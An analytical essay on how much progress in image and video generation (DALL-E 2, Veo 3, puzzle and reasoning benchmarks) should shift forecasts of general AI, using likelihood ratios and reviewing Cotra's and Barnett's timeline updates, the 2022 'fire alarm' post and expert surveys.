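A model can draw a maze without being able to solve it. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind tested the company's video generator, Veo 3, on problems that nobody had specifically trained it to solve. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze to a green one. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged informally and seven they measured.

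Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. If the attempts were independent, Veo 3 could have reached 78% by solving about one in seven attempts. On visual analogies, Veo 3 handled changes of color and size but did worse than guessing when the answer required reflecting or rotating an object.

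Google's service passes each prompt through a language model before Veo 3 receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledged that this language model had probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. This is close to the Clever Hans problem, in which the answer comes from somewhere other than the system that seems to produce it. The researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, so a language model is a less likely explanation for Veo 3's success there. They also found that changing the prompt could change the success rate on symmetry puzzles by as much as 64 percentage points, so they treated their scores as a lower limit on Veo 3's ability.

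*GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) is a harder test for image models. It contains 2,005 visual puzzles, and a model has to draw the solution without changing the rest of the picture. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro had the best overall score, 40.57 out of 100. Nano Banana 2.0 scored 32.37 and GPT Image 2 scored 29.41.

| Puzzle | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
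| Sudoku (4 by 4) | 96.15 | 72.22 | 60.26 |
| Board games | 66.69 | 44.60 | 42.03 |
| Beginner mazes | 33.33 | 29.68 | 29.68 |
| Matchstick equations | 10.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

The matchstick puzzles are hard partly because there is no partial credit. A model has to move exactly the right number of sticks, lose none, and leave a true, readable equation. Many wrong answers were true equations with a different number of sticks than the original. A low score can therefore mean the model found no solution, or that it found one but drew it badly.

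Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) separate drawing from inference more cleanly in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* They wrote three prompts for each of 1,092 scenarios. The first follows the ordinary laws of nature or society, the second changes a law and describes the result, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. An invented example would be an apple falling from a tree, an apple flying upward because gravity is reversed, and an apple coming loose where gravity is reversed. The table gives the scores assigned by Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1.

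| Model | Ordinary law | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image lost most of their points when the prompt described an unfamiliar result and they only had to draw it, so much of their trouble was in the drawing. The scoring exaggerates this drop somewhat, because a model that fails the ordinary version of a scenario automatically gets zero for the other two. Nano Banana Pro kept most of its score even when it had to work out the result. That is fair evidence that it can apply a new rule, though a language model may do the inference before the drawing starts. Reasoning in words clearly helped another model, BAGEL, whose score on the hardest prompts rose from 0.15 to 0.26 in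 a version that reasons before it draws.

Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, tested whether models answer questions better with the help of a drawn diagram, as people often do. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, described a picture meant to help with a question. An image generator drew it, and the first model was given both the original picture and the new one before answering. Across 13 pairs of models and ten tasks, the extra picture lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 percentage points on average.

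Accuracy fell most on questions about small details, where generators often changed or removed the object being asked about. In one experiment, the team varied only the picture and used the same written plan throughout. Accuracy was 60.2% with no extra picture and 49.7% with a generated one. On 43 questions where the plan called for a close-up, accuracy was 72.1% with a crop of the original photograph and 51.2% with a generated version.

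In the team's sample of failures, 66% began with a request for an unhelpful picture and 28% with a faulty drawing. The only task that improved consistently was judging whether an object would fit in a given place. But when the team held the plan fixed for one pair of models, the picture added only 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The image generators included older models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so newer ones may do better.

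### Connecting vision and language

In 2022, OpenAI's Prafulla Dhariwal presented DALL-E 2 as a step toward both human-like perception and general AI. The claim about perception has held up fairly well, because some image generators can outline objects and judge distances about as well as specialist systems.

The idea that drawing leads to general reasoning has less support so far. Language models have helped image generators follow prompts, but generated pictures usually made the answers worse in tests by Yu, Jing and colleagues.

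Drawing is also only one way to connect vision and language. The vision-language models in those tests could already answer questions about images without generating any. If general AI needs to see, being able to answer such questions may matter much more than being able to draw.

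## How much image quality should change a forecast

The quality of the images generated in 2022 is evidence that general AI is close only if images this good were more likely to appear by then with general AI close than with it far away. That could be true even if making them takes no general intelligence. If they were about equally likely either way, the forecast should not change, however impressive the images are.

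### Updating by a likelihood ratio

Probability theory has a rule for this comparison. Let H be the hypothesis that general AI will exist by some date, such as 2040, and let E be the appearance of image models as good as those of 2022. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the observation is under one hypothesis as under the other.

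Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster starts with a 20% probability of general AI by 2040, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The forecaster thinks that images as good as those from the 2022 models had a 60% chance of appearing by mid-2022 if general AI was going to arrive by 2040, and a 40% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

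Nobody can measure the ratio, and reasonable people will choose different ones. The rule is still useful because it requires two estimates, and it is easy to make only the first. The pictures are consistent both with general AI being near and with it being decades away, because the captioned images, computing power and methods were available in either case. That pulls the ratio toward 1. Someone who believed that only a general intelligence could do creative work would have put the second probability near zero and the ratio very high, so the argument from creativity would justify a large change in the forecast if it were sound.

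### Counting the same cause twice

Imagen appeared the month after DALL-E 2, and a forecaster might want to multiply by 1.5 again. That is right only if the two results are independent evidence. Otherwise the second ratio has to take the first result as known:

P(Imagen|DALL-E 2, H) / P(Imagen|DALL-E 2, not H)

Once DALL-E 2 existed, another company with similar data and the same published methods was likely to produce something comparable, whether general AI was near or not. Imagen still added some information by showing that DALL-E 2 was no fluke and that a language model trained only on text could improve pictures. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 might be fair for this evidence.

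The table continues the invented example, starting from 20%. The last two rows also count Parti, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

| Evidence counted | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 at 1.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| DALL-E 2 and Imagen, each at 1.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| DALL-E 2 at 1.5, Imagen at 1.1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| All five systems, each at 1.5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| DALL-E 2 at 1.5, the other four at 1.1 | 2.2 | 35% |

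Treating five systems as independent evidence would raise a forecast from 20% to 65% based on what was largely a single advance. Even the last row probably overstates the evidence, because each further system built on similar ideas should add less than the one before.

### Expected and unexpected pictures

Someone who had already expected such pictures should hardly change their forecast. If H is the forecast outcome and E is the appearance of the pictures, the probability of H after seeing E can't exceed P(H)/P(E), because H and E together can't be more likely than H alone. A forecaster who had given the pictures a 90% chance of appearing by mid-2022 could therefore raise a 20% forecast to about 22% at most. Some people at OpenAI were in roughly this position. In 2020 they were highly confident that image generation would improve a lot within two years, because they knew what their company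 and others were working on.

Surprise at the pictures can justify a larger change in a forecast, but it doesn't always. Suppose a forecaster had given them a 15% chance of appearing if general AI was near and a 10% chance if it was far off. Their appearance would be a surprise, but it would raise the odds that general AI was near by a factor of only 1.5. Some people who foresaw the rapid progress of the early 2020s expected general AI before 2030, while others put it about 30 years away. If both groups expected the same pictures, seeing them would be little help in judging which group was right.

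Being surprised can also show forecasters that they understand the field less well than they thought. They should then spread their forecasts over a wider range of dates, which raises the probability of both early and late arrival of general AI.

### Failures under the same rule

A failure counts against general AI by some date if it was less likely in a world where general AI arrives by then. How much it counts depends heavily on the date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leading image model had an 80% chance of mixing up red and blue cubes in 2022 if general AI was far away, but perhaps a 20% chance if general AI was due in 2024. Dividing 20% by 80% gives a ratio of 0.25, which lowers a 2% forecast for 2024 to about 0.5%. If general AI was due in 2050, the mistake would have about a 75% chance, and the ratio of 0.94 would lower a 20% forecast only to 19%. The critics could therefore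 be right that the failures made imminent general AI implausible, even though the same failures were almost no evidence against general AI by 2050.

Success and failure on a task don't have to be equally strong evidence. A system that can't learn to play decent chess probably lacks general intelligence, but programs that play superb chess have lacked it too. Image generation is similar, because a narrow system can do it.

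A forecaster should also apply the rule to the whole result, including the errors. Someone who gives the quality of the 2022 pictures a ratio of 1.5 and their compositional errors a ratio of 0.9 gets a combined ratio of 1.35, which raises the 20% forecast to about 25%.

### The argument from generality

One reason to choose a ratio well above 1 is that general methods produced the pictures. Parti used a Transformer, as language models do, and followed prompts better when Google made it larger. If much the same method works for words and pictures, it may work for many other things, and general AI may need fewer new inventions than people thought.

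After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Irpan thought that AI could win any turn-based game without hidden information if a team seriously worked on it. In 2022, something similar was starting to feel true to Irpan about any field where people had put enough of their work online. Researchers had already used Imagen to help train a generator of 3D objects.

That was still close to pictures, and Irpan stressed the word "starting" because few other fields had as much human data. Having a lot of data wasn't sufficient either. Programs that learn Atari games by playing them can collect unlimited experience, but they had not gone on to master everything else. Success with text and images, the two fields with the most data, is therefore limited evidence about whether AI could run a laboratory or a company.

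Stronger evidence for generality would be a system that improved at other tasks because it had learned to generate images. In 2022, language training mostly helped image generation instead. Imagen used a language model, and Parti's text encoder got worse at a language test after training on images. Gato, a DeepMind model from May 2022, was more direct evidence of generality than any image generator, because a single Transformer performed 604 tasks with the same parameters.

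How much image quality should change a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already assumed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, drafted an influential forecast of transformative AI. She gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough, given a large but attainable amount of computation. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that deep learning could have hit a wall in the following two years but hadn't, which made her modestly more confident. Image models were only part of that two-year record. Bayes' rule shows why her confidence rose only modestly. If inadequate methods had a 40% chance of hitting a wall within two years, not hitting one would raise the 80% only to 87%.

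### The argument from cheapness

DALL-E 2's main image model had less than 1% as many parameters as Google's language model PaLM, and Parti had about 4%. People take years to learn to paint, so if models this small can acquire the skill, perhaps the rest of human ability will also require smaller models than forecasters had expected.

Developers will usually first master the skills that take the fewest resources to develop. A forecaster would therefore expect early successes such as image generation to take few resources, whether the full range of human abilities takes few or enormously many. A success becomes informative when the skill takes far fewer resources than the forecaster had predicted for it, which requires an estimate made beforehand.

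A better argument is that the computation needed for a given result falls over time. Commenters on Cotra's post discussed research by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed a slower pace for transformative AI, with a halving about every two and a half years. She reasoned that many researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody can yet work directly on a transformative system.

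That discount turned out to be a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while the forecast had assumed 30%. The image recognition figure, a halving every 16 months, corresponds to about 68% a year, which was also too low but much closer. Over five years, 30% annual progress reduces the computation needed for a task by a factor of about four, and 200% reduces it by a factor of 243. Efficiency gains with images were therefore a useful warning about AI in general. But this evidence came from recognizing images rather than generating them, and it was public well before DALL-E 2.

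Other evidence from 2022 suggested that training a transformative model would take more computation. Cotra had estimated the size of such a model from the computation done by the human brain, and then how much data it would need. The earlier research she used implied that data should grow as the 0.8 power of model size. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that it should grow in direct proportion, so a model 1,000 times larger would need 1,000 times as much data rather than about 250 times.

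One commenter objected that discovering a more efficient recipe can only bring AI closer, since developers could still use the old one. That is right if the target is a certain level of performance. But if a forecaster holds model size fixed, as Cotra did, the same discovery raises the estimated cost. The same evidence can therefore move two forecasts in opposite directions, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed.

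### The argument from economic reach

In the 2021 AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the whole economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That would mean annual growth of about 32%, compared with about 3%.

Image-making is a small part of the economy. Suppose it accounts for 1% of output, an invented figure, and AI makes it free. People could then put the money and labor they save into other things, and total output would rise once, by about 1%. Ordinary growth produces a gain of that size in about four months. Under Cotra's definition, transformative AI would continually produce one every two weeks.

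Image generation could have a larger indirect effect if it brought AI companies customers and money to pay for bigger models. Cotra made her forecast somewhat later partly because language models had been slow to commercialize, and she had seen few applications that reliably added value beyond novelty. DALL-E 2's quick growth to 1.5 million users might have counted slightly the other way. Much of that use may also have been for novelty, but one commenter on her post had already made AI album covers for a musician friend.

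Another commenter thought large companies were holding back language models because they feared harm and bad publicity. Google gave similar reasons for withholding Imagen and Parti. If caution explains slow sales, those sales are weak evidence of what the models can do.

Some later forecasts use revenue as their main evidence. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates the growth in AI revenue since early 2023 and argues that such rapid growth usually slows. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but growth then became about ten times slower. A forecaster who reasons this way would care about image models only to the extent that people pay for them.

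### The alarm of April 2022

A few days after the announcement of DALL-E 2, an anonymous writer on LessWrong urged leaders of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about dangerous AI, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm." Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted the writer's main claim that, based on the past week's papers, there was a greater than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The writer cited DALL-E 2, PaLM and two results that researchers had announced on Twitter.

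The exact week in which companies publish is mostly chance, so four announcements in one week should lead to the same forecast as the same results spread over six months, even if they feel like a sudden acceleration. Readers also can't tell from the post how much of the 30% came from pictures and how much from PaLM.

By 10 April the writer had retracted the post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), calling it "rash and ill-conceived" in an added note. They withdrew the call for an alarm but still stood by the probabilities.

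In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) thought the original claim was strongly overstated and offered a bet at even odds. They would win if no more than one of several events, listed in the forecasting question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, happened before 2026. The events included an AI scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, an AI scoring above 90% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a training run using hardware worth a billion dollars. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. These tests were about language, mathematics and spending, so the outcome is not evidence that the pictures had been a good reason for alarm.

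Metaculus's combined forecast for the first general AI also came forward by six years that spring, to 2036. But the question required only a single system that could pass four specific tests, which is much less than doing most human intellectual work. In 2020 the forecast had been as early as 2032, and in October 2021 as late as 2047, so even after DALL-E 2 and PaLM it was later than it had been two years before. The number of people answering also grew from 284 to 354 within about a month, so some of the change may have come from newcomers with earlier forecasts, attracted by the excitement, rather than from anyone changing their mind.

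### The reasons Cotra and Barnett gave

Cotra's August 2022 update is one of the best-documented forecast changes of that year. In 2020 she had estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of about 2050. She raised the 2036 probability to 35% and moved the median to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the update in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader suggested adding that the new forecast also gave about a 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would assume the years before 2040 were safe.

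Her reasons for the earlier dates don't include image generation. The most important was that she had come to think AI could be transformative without automating science in general, because automating most AI research would speed up progress enough to reach the rest soon afterward. She also thought it less necessary for the first transformative systems to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and she corrected an estimate of computing prices that had been wrong by a factor of nearly ten.

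Some of her reasons did concern recent results. She cited the continued success of larger models and faster progress on several benchmarks than forecasters had predicted. A commenter pointed out that the surprise came mainly from two language benchmarks, MMLU and the set of mathematics problems. Results on two others, which tested the recognition of images and of actions in video, were closer to the forecasts.

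Cotra also calculated the likelihood ratio implied by her change:

(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3.05

This covers everything she had observed and rethought in two years. Three independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each would exceed it, since 1.5³ is about 3.4, so 1.5 for image models alone is generous. A ratio of 1.1 would have raised her original 15% to only about 16%.

Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, explained a similar change that December without mentioning images. His median date for transformative AI was now 2047 and his most likely single year was 2035, though he had previously thought much later dates more plausible. Like Cotra, he defined transformative AI by economic growth, in his case world output growing by more than 30% in a year. His main reason for the change was that language models had turned out to be closer to reliable, many-step reasoning than he had believed.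 He also cited a forecasting model he had built, the benefits of scale, companies' willingness to spend far more on training, and the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. He expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

Barnett's last reason was that almost everyone else was moving toward earlier dates. Their forecasts can be good evidence, because they may have known things he didn't. But if they had moved because of the same language models, counting both the models and the change in their forecasts would count the same evidence twice. Barnett tried to allow for this by adjusting for what he called the bandwagon effect.

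### People who had not been watching

Some people may also have changed their forecasts in 2022 because they hadn't paid much attention to AI before its results became visible. One participant in the forum debates suggested this and listed 30 notable results from that year. Four were image generators and two were video generators. The rest included language models, robots, a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy, and a huge expansion of a database of protein structures.

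Barnett described a similar experience. ChatGPT impressed him more than almost any earlier language model, but he attributed his change of mind to his previous ignorance rather than to major new abilities. He had tried the older GPT-3 but had never been good at finding prompts that brought out what it could do.

The public had a similar experience with pictures, because few people had seen GLIDE. Someone who learned in April about progress made the previous winter had good reason to correct an outdated forecast, but not to conclude that progress had suddenly accelerated.

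Generated images probably had a special role in changing forecasts, because anyone can judge an image in a second, while seeing what is new about a language model takes knowledge and patience. The images may have led people to look at AI more closely, and the language models those people then found may have changed their forecasts. In that case, the images would have influenced many forecasts without being the main evidence for them.

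### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys provide a broader view than a few well-known forecasters. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses from researchers who had published at two major conferences. It ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, soon after DALL-E 2 and Imagen appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals.

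Both surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than most definitions of general AI.

| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The median date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years in the following 14 months. If the pictures of spring 2022 had been a major shock to researchers, some effect should have shown up in that summer's survey, but the 10% date had become later since 2016. The comparison can't rule out an effect, because there was no survey from early 2022 and disappointments elsewhere might have hidden it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 50% date of 2060 from a late 2019 survey of researchers,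 but that survey used different wording.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so language models are the obvious explanation for the 13-year change. But image models also improved over the same months, and the surveys didn't ask people why they chose their dates, so the totals can't show how much image models contributed.

The questions about particular tasks are a little more informative. None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was drawing a picture from a description. Among the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, Grace and colleagues found statistically significant changes for seven, all toward earlier dates. Five of the seven involved written or spoken language. The largest change, about six years, was for writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Making a realistic video of a scene from a new angle, the task closest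 to image generation, moved by about two years. Two tasks that involved recognizing unfamiliar objects moved by about a year or less, too little to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits a change driven mainly by language models, although one or two of the seven results could be due to chance because the team tested so many tasks.

The dates themselves deserve little trust because they depend heavily on the question's wording. In 2023, people asked for the year with a 50% chance of automating every task gave a date 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities in fixed years implied one 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. These differences are larger than the change from 2022 to 2023. That change is more informative than the dates because the wording stayed nearly the same.

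A better study would show some researchers only new image results and others only new language results, then compare how much each group's forecasts changed. Without a study like this, any estimate of how much image results changed expert opinion is partly a guess.

### Whether pictures led or followed

AI pictures were ahead of language models mainly in how soon ordinary people could appreciate them. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and PaLM came out in the same month as DALL-E 2. Image quality seemed to lead because the public saw convincing AI pictures several months before it saw ChatGPT.

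Since then, the ability of image models to follow complicated prompts, such as putting a key in the right character's hand, has been a better sign of general progress than the visual quality of their images. Visual quality became high early, in fairly small models that could do little else, and it has kept improving alongside language models without any clear sign of driving their progress. Prompt-following mostly improved with advances in language models, which rewrote prompts, became part of the image generators and eventually planned the pictures.

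Forecasters also have more direct evidence than image quality. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) focuses on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If that length kept doubling every 170 days, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. It also cites some company researchers who expect AI to automate AI research soon.

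Those measures are closer to the events that people want to forecast. In Cotra's account, automating AI research would bring on transformative AI, so progress in programming is evidence about a step in that process. Pictures matter only as evidence about methods, costs or demand, and by 2026 forecasters could observe all three more directly.
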